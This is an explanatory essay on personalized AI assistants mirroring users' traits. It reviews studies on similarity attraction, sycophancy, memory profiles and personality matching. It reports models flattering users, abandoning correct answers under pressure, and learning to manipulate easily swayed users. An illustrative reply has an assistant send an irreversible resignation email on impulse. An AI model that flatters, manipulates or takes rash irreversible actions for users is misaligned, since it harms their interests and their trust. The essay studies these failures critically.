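# Which user traits a personalized assistant should decline to mirror

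## What does it mean for an assistant to mirror a user's traits?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary conversation. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to write a plausible reply. Early versions kept nothing from one conversation to the next, but current ones can remember information about users and adjust their replies accordingly. For example, a user who once mentioned being vegetarian gets vegetarian recipes from then on.

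The same adjustment can extend to a person's temperament. Someone who writes in impatient bursts may get curt answers, and someone who frets may get answers that give them more to worry about. An assistant mirrors a user when its reply reproduces or goes along with a trait or state the user shows. It complements the user when it replies with the opposite, such as calm to anger. People mirror each other constantly. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) lists body language, speech, appearance, values, desires and fears among the things people copy. Much of this helps people get along, though two anxious friends can also make each other more anxious.

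### Traits and states

A trait is a lasting, automatic pattern of thinking, feeling and behaving that holds across situations. A state has the same content but doesn't last as long, as Bauditz, Gander and colleagues (2026) explain in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*. For example, being easily worried is a trait, while being worried tonight about tomorrow's scan is a state.

The standard model of personality traits is the Big Five, which rates people on five continuous scales: openness (curiosity, willingness to entertain new ideas), conscientiousness (self-control, diligence, attention to detail), extraversion (energy, boldness, sociability), agreeableness (kindness, cooperation) and neuroticism (a tendency to feel worry, anger or gloom). Words like "hostile", "anxious" and "impulsive" describe narrower traits. Anxiety is part of neuroticism. Hostility combines low agreeableness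 with the angry part of neuroticism. Impulsivity includes both low conscientiousness and trouble resisting urges, which psychologists often count as part of neuroticism too.

Traits are a poor guide to how a person will act or feel at any single moment. According to figures that Bauditz and colleagues cite, differences between people account for only 18 to 33 per cent of the variation in Big Five states. The rest is variation within each person from moment to moment, plus some measurement noise. Extraversion varies the most, and agreeableness is comparatively steady. The influential Whole Trait Theory therefore treats a trait as a distribution of states. An irritable person is irritable more often than most people but is still calm at times.

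A single furious message is good evidence that a user is angry at that moment, but weak evidence that they have an angry temperament. An assistant that records the anger as a trait from that message alone has made a mistake, whether or not it then mirrors the anger.

### How an assistant comes to know its user

Personalization means adapting an assistant's replies to what it knows about the user. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems*, distinguishes this from the assistant's personality, which is the character or voice it presents. A developer can give the assistant the same personality for every user. For example, "Monday", a moody version of ChatGPT, can be moody even with a cheerful user, in which case it isn't mirroring anyone.

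Settings are the most open way for an assistant to learn about a user. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes controls for warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji, which change the style of the replies but not the model's capabilities. Users can also type custom instructions about what the model should know and how it should respond.

Stored memory is less visible. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's memory in April 2024, the model made notes during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an explicit request to remember a trip. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that reads past chats and automatically selects what to keep. OpenAI's *Dreaming* announces the 2026 version of that process, which updates stored information about the user over time and provides a summary the user can inspect and correct. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that this summary may omit details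 and that memory can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail. A memory profile is a stored summary that the model reads before it replies, whether or not the user sees the same text.

An assistant can also infer temperament from conversation. Jain and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot for about two weeks, averaging 90 queries each, and then asked two models to guess each student's personality from the record. The students mostly rated the guesses somewhat or very accurate, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because people readily recognise themselves in vague descriptions. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) uses a stricter check, comparing a model's Big Five scores from guided conversation with those from a standard questionnaire. Outside research, an AI ethicist in Nautilus' *AI Already Knows Us Too Well* (2025) describes logging in to an ordinary chatbot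 and finding an unprompted offer to write a description of the user, based on past chats, to share on social media.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes each step from a user's traits to a model's replies. The team at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a model on five consecutive days. For one group, a second model turned each person's answers to a long survey into a plain-English description without numbers. For example, a high neuroticism score became "often worries or feels stressed". The conversation model received this description along with instructions, one of which told it to try to match the user's tone and emotional intensity, but to avoid catastrophizing or raising the emotional pitch. The team had reason to add that warning, having seen the model escalate the emotion in some conversations during a pilot with 119 people.

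It is hard to write one instruction that gets an assistant to match a user's intensity without ever adding to it, partly because "tone" covers several things.

### Four layers

A reply can match a user in its manner, its emotion, its judgement or its action.

An assistant can mirror a user's traits in its manner, emotion, judgement and action. *Manner* is length, formality, pace and choice of words. *Emotion* is the feeling a reply displays, such as anger or worry. The user sees only the text, so it doesn't matter here whether the model feels anything. *Judgement* is the reading of events that a reply accepts, such as that a colleague is a thief, a headache is a tumour or a business cannot fail. *Action* is carrying out the user's impulse immediately, such as by sending a message or buying shares. Action mattered less when assistants could only talk, but it may matter most now that they can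 send email and spend money.

The judgement layer is difficult because an assistant usually has only one person's account. Bauditz and colleagues distinguish the situations people meet from how they interpret them. Someone high in neuroticism might report a hostile office because the office is hostile, or because they hear neutral remarks as threats. When the researchers put 189 people through standardized group sessions, so that everyone met roughly the same situation, people's momentary states were still associated with how they perceived it. A user's report of a meeting reflects partly the meeting and partly the user's state, and the assistant can't easily separate the two.

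Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, use a coarser division. Affective alignment is adapting tone, warmth and emotional validation to the user. Epistemic alignment is adopting the user's beliefs or giving way under pressure, and a model that resists this keeps its epistemic independence. They argue that personalization should ideally change only the affective side. This seems right but incomplete, because the affective side includes both terse and panicky writing, and there is little reason to expect both to affect a frightened reader in the same way. Believing a user and carrying out the user's impulse can also occur separately, as the following case shows.

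### A resignation email at midnight

At ten past midnight, a user writes to her assistant, which can send messages from her work account: "Mark presented my analysis as his own AGAIN. In front of the director. I'm done. Write my resignation and send it now."

A mirroring reply might read: "Again?! In front of the director? That's theft, and everyone in that room let him do it. You're right, you're done there. I've sent your message: 'I resign with immediate effect.'"

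A complementing reply might be: "Thank you for telling me about this. A meeting like that can look different after a night's sleep, and there may be an innocent explanation for how Mark presented the work. I suggest leaving the question of your job alone this evening and returning to it tomorrow, when you have time to consider the options properly."

A reply that adapts only its manner might read: "You're furious and you want out tonight. Your resignation is in your drafts. It's two lines and gives no reasons. I haven't sent it. I can't tell from here what Mark was up to. Do you still want it sent at nine? If so, I'll send it."

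| Layer | Mirroring reply | Complementing reply | Manner-only reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manner | Matches: clipped, no greeting | Opposes: long, formal, slow | Matches: clipped, no greeting |
| Emotion | Matches: sounds outraged | Opposes: sounds serene | Does not match: names the anger without voicing it |
| Judgement | Matches: Mark stole the work and quitting is right | Opposes: suggests Mark may be innocent | Does not match: leaves Mark's motives open |
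| Action | Matches: sends the email | Opposes: puts the whole matter off | Does not match: writes a draft and holds it |

A strict reader could call the bottom right cell a partial match, because writing the draft does half of what she asked. But she cannot undo the other half, which is sending it.

Taking the opposite view from an angry user, as the complementing reply does, doesn't guarantee getting the facts right, because the assistant has no more evidence that Mark is innocent than that he is guilty. The complementing reply is also the most likely to make her close the window and write the email herself.

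All three replies respond to a state. Now suppose her memory profile accurately describes her as "quick-tempered, decides fast, hates being slowed down". An assistant that mirrored these traits might be combative on a Sunday morning when she is in a good mood and asking about bicycle tyres. At midnight, it would see the same description as a reason to send the email without checking. Without memory of her, the assistant could respond only to her current mood.

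### Empathy and sycophancy

The manner-only reply shows a kind of empathy, since it tells her that she is furious. *Cognitive* empathy is identifying what another person feels. *Analysis of the Emotional Dynamics*, an article on teenagers who witness bullying, points out that this does not require sharing the feeling. Other definitions of empathy do require it. *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* uses one in which the empathic person has a feeling similar to the other person's and knows that it came from them. That knowledge distinguishes empathy from emotional contagion, the mostly automatic spread of a feeling from one person to another. *Susceptibility to positive versus negative emotional contagion* notes that psychologists have also called contagion "mirroring", which is one source of confusion about the word.

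In 1959, the psychotherapist Carl Rogers distinguished empathy from identification. He wrote that an empathic listener senses another person's hurt "as if" it were their own, and that a listener who loses the "as if" is identifying with that person. For an assistant, the distinction concerns what the reply displays. If a user is angry, "You're furious" displays empathy because it attributes the anger to the user. "That's theft, and everyone in that room let him do it" displays identification because it expresses the anger as the assistant's own.

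Sycophancy is harder to distinguish from mirroring, partly because researchers disagree about how the two relate. Jain and colleagues treat sycophancy as the subset of mirroring in which a model excessively reflects a user's views or flattering self-image. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, define it as inappropriate agreement, without reference to the user's character. Under their definition, a model is sycophantic when it goes along with what users assert, want or believe about themselves in situations that call for a correction, a caveat or pushback, but not when it agrees with a user who is right.

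On that definition, an assistant can be sycophantic without mirroring any trait. For example, it might abandon the correct date of a treaty when a user who has the date wrong asks "Are you sure?" It can also mirror a trait without being sycophantic, as when it gives a brusque person a brusque but accurate answer. Sycophancy and mirroring overlap at the judgement layer, where the assistant endorses an account that the user's trait or mood has coloured.

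They differ again when the assistant acts. Suppose Mark really did steal the analysis, and the assistant has the files to prove it. Agreeing with her about the theft is then correct, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues would not count it as a failure. But she could still lose a reference and three months' pay if the assistant sends her resignation at ten past midnight. An assistant that isn't sycophantic about the facts could therefore still harm her by acting quickly.

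### Whose interests?

The question is for which traits, and at which layer, matching works against interests the user would recognise as their own. A developer's dislike of a trait is therefore not enough reason for an assistant to decline to match it. Some people find bluntness unattractive, for example, but a blunt user loses nothing by getting blunt answers.

Kelley and Riedl built a test of this kind of conflict from 250 model-written scenarios, each pairing a person's genuine long-term objective with an immediate preference that undermines it. In one, a person who needs to avoid injury is drawn to extreme workouts over a gradual build-up. The design is useful for comparing models, but each scenario states which of the two wishes is deeper, which is the hardest part to determine.

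Suppose a woman wants to send a resignation email at midnight. An assistant could test whether she means it by asking again at nine the next morning, which would work well for many people. But she may have a new job lined up and have been putting the email off since spring. Or she may have spent four years in a job that makes her miserable because she calms down every morning. In either case, the midnight message is closer to what she wants than anything she would say the next morning, and an assistant that always waited would give her caution too much weight.

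## Do people prefer assistants that resemble them, and does resemblance help them?

When an assistant declines to match its user, its manner usually comes from its developer. Northeastern Global News (2026) reports that researchers tested popular chatbots from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic and found that many expressed personality traits strongly by default. If the default is bubbly, a reserved user has to put up with the developer's preference every day unless the assistant matches them.

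A practical argument for resemblance is that people stop using an assistant that grates on them, and then it can't help them. People who feel at ease may also tell it more. *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2026) describes an earlier study in which people disclosed more personal information to a chatbot that was about as assertive as they were. *The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025) cites another in which people found a task less demanding when the chatbot aligned its language with theirs. An anxious user might describe a symptom only to an assistant that sounds a little worried too. Some psychotherapists match parts of a client's manner for similar reasons.

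All of this depends on people actually liking assistants that resemble them.

### Similarity attraction

Similarity attraction is the tendency to like people who resemble us. The psychologist Donn Byrne studied it from the early 1960s, beginning with shared attitudes. Later researchers found that people also like those with similar personalities. One explanation is that similar people understand and validate each other more, which may also be why some people with a low opinion of themselves seek out others who confirm that opinion.

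The rival idea, complementarity, is that people prefer someone who supplies what they lack. Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Personality Model*, give the example of a disorganized person who prefers a highly conscientious machine.

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues began testing whether this carries over to computers. They argued that people apply social rules to machines automatically, even when they would deny doing so. In 1996 Moon and Nass found that dominant people were more attracted to a computer whose pre-written messages were dominant, and submissive people to one whose messages were submissive. In 2001 Nass and Lee found that extraverts preferred an extraverted synthetic voice, although the effect was weaker in text. But in 2000 Isbister and Nass had found that people tended to favour an on-screen character whose personality complemented their own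 rather than matching it.

*Personalised Chats with Voice Assistants* cites work by Braun and colleagues in which drivers liked and trusted an in-car assistant more when its personality matched theirs. In *Making conversations with chatbots more personalized*, Shumanov and Johnson (2021) used more than 57,000 chatbot interactions to predict customers' personalities and match the chatbot to them. Customers were more engaged and more willing to buy when the chatbot was about as extraverted as they were.

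Most of these systems followed scripts. A large language model can maintain a personality throughout an unscripted conversation, which allows a much more direct test.

### Chatbots that copy anxiety, extraversion or a whole profile

*Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026) reports three such tests. In each, people chatted with two versions of a model, knowing that they were talking to an AI. They rated six statements about each version, such as "I felt that they understood me" and "I would chat with them again", from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The affiliation score was the average of these ratings, with negatively worded items reversed.

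The anxiety experiment had 100 participants, but the analysis covered only 89, leaving out those whose chats were unusually short or long. Both chatbots were GPT-4, with instructions to write like a person chatting with a friend, show interest in the other person and keep to two or three sentences. One chatbot's instructions also included an anxious person's answers to a standard anxiety questionnaire, such as "I almost always feel nervous and restless", while the other's included a non-anxious person's answers. The model could see only the last eight turns, so that it would not drift towards the participant's writing style.

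On average, people preferred the non-anxious chatbot, which scored 0.61, while the anxious one scored below zero. But more anxious people tended to like the anxious chatbot more (a rank correlation of 0.30), mainly in how similar to it and how understood by it they felt. People's anxiety was not clearly related to how much they liked the non-anxious one.

The correlation compares how much anxious and calmer people liked the anxious chatbot. It doesn't show that anxious people prefer that chatbot to the non-anxious one, because an anxious participant could have liked the anxious chatbot more than a calm participant did and still have liked the non-anxious one better.

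The researchers also had a separate copy of GPT-4 label each message as positive, negative, neutral or mixed. People generally wrote more negative messages to the anxious chatbot, and the difference was larger for more anxious people (a correlation of 0.28). This is the closest the three experiments came to showing an effect on the user, but it is hard to interpret because the researchers did not compare people's moods before and after the chats. Anxious people may have become more worried by talking to the chatbot, talked about nerves only because it had mentioned its own, or felt relieved to air their worries to something that seemed to share them.

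The experiment also didn't quite compare worry with calm. The non-anxious chatbot's most distinctive words included "awesome" and "absolutely", which sound more enthusiastic than calm. Neither chatbot's role was to help the user. The experiment tested a companion that expressed worry about its own life, which is different from an assistant that expresses worry about the user's scan.

The extraversion experiment worked the same way, with 97 of 100 people analysed. Overall, neither chatbot was significantly more popular. Extraverts liked the extraverted chatbot more than other people did (a correlation of 0.28), but introverts showed no special liking for the introverted one. Castiello and colleagues suggest that introversion and calm are hard to convey in a short written chat. In this experiment, the chatbot's personality did not significantly affect the tone of people's messages.

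The last experiment copied whole personalities. It was the only one that the researchers preregistered, publishing their hypotheses and main analysis in advance. One hundred people filled in a Big Five questionnaire, which scored them from −2 to +2 on each trait, and then chatted with two versions of GPT-4.1. The "mirror" version had the person's own scores, and the "inverse" version had those scores multiplied by −1, so someone with +2 for openness got an inverse chatbot with −2.

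Of the 100 participants, 64 per cent felt more affiliation with the mirror chatbot than with the other one, and its average advantage was a little over half a standard deviation. The advantage was larger for people with more extreme profiles, whose two chatbots differed more.

This is probably the best evidence that similarity attraction extends to modern chatbots, but it has a serious confound. People tend to describe themselves as agreeable, and Rahman and Desai's participants averaged about 4 out of 5 on that trait. Reversing an agreeable person's profile produces a disagreeable chatbot. The mirror chatbots wrote more positive messages and fewer negative ones, so people may have preferred them for being pleasant rather than similar.

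Disagreeable people should prefer their inverse if everyone likes agreeable chatbots, and their mirror if people like chatbots that resemble them. In an exploratory analysis, Castiello and colleagues found that the preference for the mirror was stronger in more agreeable people, as a general preference for agreeable chatbots would predict. That explanation also fits an earlier study by Völkel and Kaya, summarized by Rahman and Desai, in which most users liked disagreeable chatbots less, whatever their own agreeableness. The evidence on neuroticism is less clear. If people generally prefer calm chatbots, worriers should prefer their inverse, but the result leaned slightly towards the mirror and was not statistically significant.

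There is some reason to think that anxious people like anxious chatbots, but hardly any to think that hostile people like hostile ones.

### Shared opinions, shared personality and copied style

Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, compared resemblance in personality with resemblance in opinion. They had 1,000 people in the UK spend three to five minutes talking with a chatbot about a question such as whether to tax the rich more or whether space exploration is worth the money. They randomly assigned the chatbot to be extraverted or introverted, and to argue for one side or the other.

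People who shared the chatbot's opinion trusted it more and found it more competent, warmer and more satisfying to talk to. Sharing its level of extraversion did not improve these ratings. For trust, the standardized effect was 0.22 for a matching opinion and −0.07 for a matching personality. Introverts and extraverts rated the extraverted chatbot about equally, and introverts rated the introverted one lower than extraverts did. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts may struggle to keep a conversation going when the chatbot doesn't lead it. If so, introverts would benefit from a chatbot whose personality complements theirs.

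Unlike in Castiello and colleagues' study, extraverts in Eder and colleagues' study had no special liking for the extraverted chatbot. The tasks may explain the difference, since Castiello's participants chatted as if with a friend, where liveliness is much of the appeal, while Eder's debated a policy. Introverts did not particularly like an introverted chatbot in either study.

Of the four layers, a shared opinion is a match in judgement, while extraversion shows mostly in manner and emotion. So people's clearest preference was for an assistant that agreed with them.

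Matching has even less support in a study of a practical task. Rahman and Desai asked 150 people to plan a day trip to New York with one of three versions of GPT-4o, which expressed all the Big Five traits at a low, medium or high level. (They used emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, so the low version was anxious as well as unfriendly and careless.) The medium version got the best ratings overall. Users whose own trait scores were closer to the chatbot's tended to rate it higher for trust, likeability, intelligence and three other qualities, with correlations of 0.23 to 0.30.

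Most people were closer to the medium chatbot than to either extreme, so the best-designed chatbot was usually also the most similar one. Once Rahman and Desai accounted for which version people had used, similarity explained only another 2.5 per cent of the variation in trust, which was barely significant, and added nothing significant for the other five ratings. Their statement that alignment "further enhanced outcomes" overstates this result.

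Brandt and Wang tested manner alone. They gave 162 people a ten-minute chat with a companion chatbot that either kept a friendly, moderately formal style or adapted its style to the user without saying so. The adaptive system analysed small words, such as pronouns and prepositions, in the user's last five messages, then told the model how to write its next reply, for instance casually and sociably. People were less satisfied with the adaptive chatbot and found it less personal. They also rated it as less adaptive than the chatbot with the fixed style (3.74 against 4.14 out of 5).

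Brandt and Wang think the shifts in style made the chatbot seem incoherent, which is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. Their adaptive chatbot was also no closer to users' style on average than the fixed one. It only kept the resemblance steadier as the chat went on. The result counts against covert, turn-by-turn mimicry more than against matching in general. An assistant that settles on short answers for a user who likes them would not have this problem.

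The researchers also tested whether people prefer adaptation that they control. Participants who designed a picture for the chatbot felt more rapport with it than those who chose a ready-made one (3.96 against 3.53). But neither group differed significantly from people whose chatbot had no picture, so this is weak evidence for user control as an alternative to mimicry.

Spagnolli and Gamberini (2025), in *Similarity attracts, or does it?*, found that people who saw a simulated health assistant as more like themselves were no more engaged by the conversation. Participants rated the assistant's personality, their own, and how engaging they found the conversation. The researchers add that matching requires collecting data about users' personalities, which is a large sacrifice of privacy if the experience is no better.

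### Liking an assistant and benefiting from it

Castiello and colleagues hope that tuning a chatbot's personality to its users could improve patients' care, but warn that it might also worsen delusions. Their experiments can't test either possibility, because they measured only people's ratings of the chats and the tone of what people wrote. Brandt and Wang measured ratings made straight after the chat, and Spagnolli and Gamberini measured engagement. *Mind the Style* (2026) makes the same point about research on chatbot style more widely. It describes an effect on people's perceptions, and calls the effect on task success an open question.

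Rahman and Desai recorded how many people finished planning their trip in ten minutes. Of the 50 people in each group, 44 finished with the low-expression chatbot, 41 with the medium one and 45 with the high one. Those differences are too small to mean much, but the best-liked chatbot didn't help more people finish. Shumanov and Johnson looked at purchases, which matter outside the conversation but matter most to the seller. A customer who buys more because the chatbot is congenial may or may not be better off.

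Eder and colleagues measured people's opinions before and after a discussion with a chatbot. People rated a chatbot that agreed with them as more persuasive, but they changed their minds more after talking to one that disagreed. This is partly to be expected, since a chatbot that already agrees has less to change. Still, how persuasive an assistant feels is a poor guide for someone who wants it to test their thinking.

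*Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025), a study of mental health chatbots cloned from their users, comes closest to showing a health benefit. One participant reported sometimes being more honest with the chatbot than with a therapist. The 29 people with a highly believable clone were slightly more motivated to engage in therapy than the 60 in a comparison group (averages of 0.38 and 0.12). But that difference was small compared with the variation in people's answers (standard deviations above 0.8), and those with believable clones may have differed from the others to begin with. The same participants were still engaged with their clones in a follow-up, so novelty probably doesn't explain their engagement. Motivation for therapy is a promising measure, but it doesn't show whether people's mental health improved.

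The best evidence on effects outside the conversation concerns agreement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. A single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it, and more convinced that they were right. They still trusted and preferred the sycophantic model. Their willingness was only a stated intention, and they might have behaved better than they intended. Agreement is the form of matching that people most reliably like, and also the one with the clearest evidence of harm.

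That result doesn't automatically extend to temperament. Agreeing with a user that a colleague is a thief could damage that working relationship in a way that writing short, blunt sentences could not. When only the user's comfort is at stake, as is often the case with length and formality, the benefit is that the user likes the response, and the user is the best judge of that.

An anxious user's comfort and long-term interests may conflict. None of the personality-matching experiments measured whether people were better or worse off afterwards, so they don't show whether an anxious person who likes an anxious assistant is helped or harmed by it. To find out, researchers would have to give anxious people either an anxious or a calm assistant for several weeks and then measure their anxiety.

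A longitudinal randomized trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), had part of that design. One ChatGPT voice had instructions to reflect the user's emotions when that felt right, and another had instructions to stay neutral whatever the user felt. But the reflecting voice also had instructions to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and to express feelings of its own, while the neutral one was formal and distant. Any of these differences in style could explain a difference between the two groups, so even this trial could not isolate the effect of mirroring.

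## How far do current models already mirror their users?

Companies train AI assistants partly on human approval. People read two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The company then trains the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If people choose agreeable replies slightly more often than the quality of those replies justifies, the assistant learns to be agreeable, even though nobody asked for that.

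In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. They also analysed a large set of human choices between replies, released by Anthropic, and found that a reply's agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors that people would choose it.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also said that memory could make the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that it generally did.

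Training on approval can also teach a model to treat some people differently from others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of these users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. A test that averaged over all the users could easily have missed this.

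### A weak preference for agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta measured how strongly people prefer agreeable replies by grading 41,783 examples from three public collections of human choices. In the Anthropic collection that Sharma and colleagues had used, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9 per cent. The gap was slightly smaller in Chatbot Arena, where users of a public website vote on competing replies, and almost disappeared in Community Alignment, whose raters come from five countries. In all three collections, the most common result was a tie.

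Much of this preference is harmless, because people often prefer agreement when they are right. But when users made mistaken claims about morals and relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the setting matters, because voters on an open website may pick the reply they personally like, while raters in a study of values may judge more carefully.

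One study concludes that the usual explanation, that raters reward flattery, is too simple. However, the researchers only graded the data and didn't train a model on it, and even a weak preference for flattery could matter if training amplifies it.

Their second experiment, in which an AI judge scored the replies instead of people, shows amplification of this kind. The team had Claude Opus write scoring instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to show either each value or its opposite. After ten training steps, the two groups' rates of inappropriate agreement differed by an average of 0.3 percentage points. After 1,000 steps, they differed by 3 points,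 in the same direction for all 20 values.

The team had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Among 20 values picked at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. The experiment therefore shows how a well-meant instruction can produce sycophancy, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

### Two weeks of real conversations

An assistant that agrees equally with everyone isn't mirroring anyone in particular. To test whether information about a user changes how models respond, Jain and colleagues gave models the conversations from their two-week study of 38 students. They distinguished *agreement sycophancy*, which is excessive agreement or flattery, from *perspective sycophancy*, which is excessive reflection of the user's views and can happen without explicit agreement. For example, a model might explain a tax policy to a conservative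 from a conservative angle.

To test agreement, the team took ten conflicts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour. In each case the forum had decided the person asking was in the wrong. Five models judged the conflicts when given no background, a student's chats, or a memory profile summarizing those chats. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong.

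| Model (results from Jain and colleagues) | Sycophantic replies with no background | Change with the student's chats | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

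Gemini 2.5 Pro cleared the user of blame in 30 per cent of replies without a memory profile and in roughly 75 per cent with one.

The students' personalities don't seem to explain the increase. For the two models that had guessed the students' personalities, the accuracy of the guess made no significant difference to how much the model agreed. Even long text unrelated to the student raised agreement by 9 points in Gemini and 15 in Llama. The prompt containing the memory profile also included an instruction to personalize the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction may have mattered more than the profile's contents.

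Perspective sycophancy did depend on the user. Students read pairs of short explanations of US policies, one written with access to their chats and one without, and rated how close each came to their own politics on a four-point scale. Access to the chats made no significant difference on average. But when a model inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations came a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views than when it could not infer them at all. This is mirroring of opinions in the strict sense, because the replies change with the user's views. Jain and colleagues did not run an equivalent test for tone or mood.

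Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test with 3,298 messages, each designed to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular invented user when it shouldn't. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Using another user's profile instead made little difference.

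The content of the profile did matter in this test, probably because it fitted the user's claim. Jain and colleagues' ten conflicts had no connection to the students, but the students' profiles had a large effect, which is another reason to suspect that the instruction to personalize caused the effect. The newest models Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, have since had successors, so the exact figures may be out of date.

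### Tone and judgement

Kelley and Riedl asked whether a profile changes a model's tone, its judgement or both. They invented 500 users by randomly drawing a high or low level of each Big Five trait, along with age, gender, education, employment, social class and two kinds of intelligence. GPT-4o turned each set of traits into a short self-description. Nine models then answered questions with and without a randomly chosen description, and another model compared the two replies. If the descriptions made no difference, the replies written with them would win about half the comparisons.

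Two of their five datasets consisted of requests for advice. One had 250 open-ended personal questions, and the other had 250 conflicts from the same Reddit forum, again with the user at fault.

| How often the personalized reply did this more (averages from Kelley and Riedl) | Personal advice | Moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Validated the user's emotions | 66% | 64% |
| Used tentative language | 70% | 68% |
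| Accepted the user's framing of the problem | 27% | 51% |
| Held the user responsible | Not measured | 50% |

The emotional effect was significant in six of the nine models for personal advice and in seven for moral judgement. A reply counted as validating if it included lines like "that must be tough" or "your feelings are valid", so a model could score highly without sounding upset itself.

The descriptions of users' traits didn't generally make models more lenient towards users who were at fault. In personal advice, they made models more likely to question how the user saw the problem. Kelley and Riedl interpret this as greater independence, because knowing someone's traits lets a model offer a different diagnosis.

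This interpretation may be too generous. The descriptions had no connection to the questions, so a model that blamed a user's perfectionism was using a trait the researchers had assigned at random. The judge also recorded only whether a reply challenged the user's framing, not whether the challenge was any good. A reply that brought up a user's neuroticism when her landlord wouldn't fix a leaking roof could therefore count as a challenge.

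In the third dataset, the model argued for an assigned position as a debating partner, and the user then said they strongly agreed or disagreed. When the model had a description of the user, its next reply was more open to the user's opinion in 70 per cent of comparisons. Kelley and Riedl conclude that personalization makes models more independent as advisers but less independent as peers.

Part of that contrast comes from the scoring. In the debates, "openness" meant using more words like "might" and "perhaps", asking more questions and acknowledging more of the other side. When models used similar language in the advice tests, Kelley and Riedl counted it as a change in tone. The descriptions made models more tentative in both roles.

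A longer debate is a better test of whether a model changes its position. Kelley and Riedl had two copies of Qwen3 235B argue for ten rounds. The defending copy became more likely to change sides as the debate went on, but giving it a description of its opponent didn't significantly increase how often it switched. It switched more often when the opponent argued from personal experience, with stories about family, work and why the issue mattered to them. Real users can tell such stories even when the assistant has no memory profile of them.

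They found the same pattern in GoalPref-Bench, their set of 250 scenarios in which a user's goals and preferences conflict. The simulated user was instructed to resist any advice that required effort, play down the difficulties and ask for shortcuts. The model had notes explaining why honest advice would help the user and why pleasing the user would earn better reviews. Over the ten rounds, the model increasingly gave in to the user's immediate preference. A description of the user made no difference, but appeals to personal experience made the problem worse.

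Kelley and Riedl class these conversations as peer interactions, but the model's stated job was to help a client reach a goal, which sounds more like advising. With only one model tested, it is hard to tell how much the role matters. Persistence and personal appeals explain these results at least as well as the role does.

The last dataset had multiple-choice questions in law and philosophy, with a user who insisted on a wrong answer. Adding a description of the user did not consistently make models more likely to agree, so these descriptions seem to have less influence on questions with a definite answer than on open-ended conversation.

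### What happens when a system chooses its own memories

These experiments used fixed profiles, but a commercial memory system has to decide what to keep from earlier conversations and when to use it, and it can get either decision wrong.

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested the first stage with a benchmark called MIST. In each test, a simulated user expressed a mistaken belief in conversation, and the model later answered a related question. Given the whole conversation, GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer 5.7 per cent of the time on moral questions it had answered correctly without any background. Given only the notes made by a memory system called Mem0, it switched 41.2 per cent of the time.

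Bensal and colleagues think the main cause is that the notes keep what the user said but leave out the context that corrected it. If the user had admitted the mistake during the conversation, the notes usually included the admission, and the problem largely disappeared. A note about temperament could go wrong in the same way if it describes a user as "quick-tempered" but omits what provoked the outbursts.

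The second stage is deciding when a memory is relevant. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) found that memory systems retrieved notes even for unrelated questions, and that models gave those notes more weight than the question. Adding memory reduced models' scores by 26 to 61 per cent. The scores cover irrelevant and repetitive replies as well as sycophancy, so the drop doesn't measure sycophancy alone.

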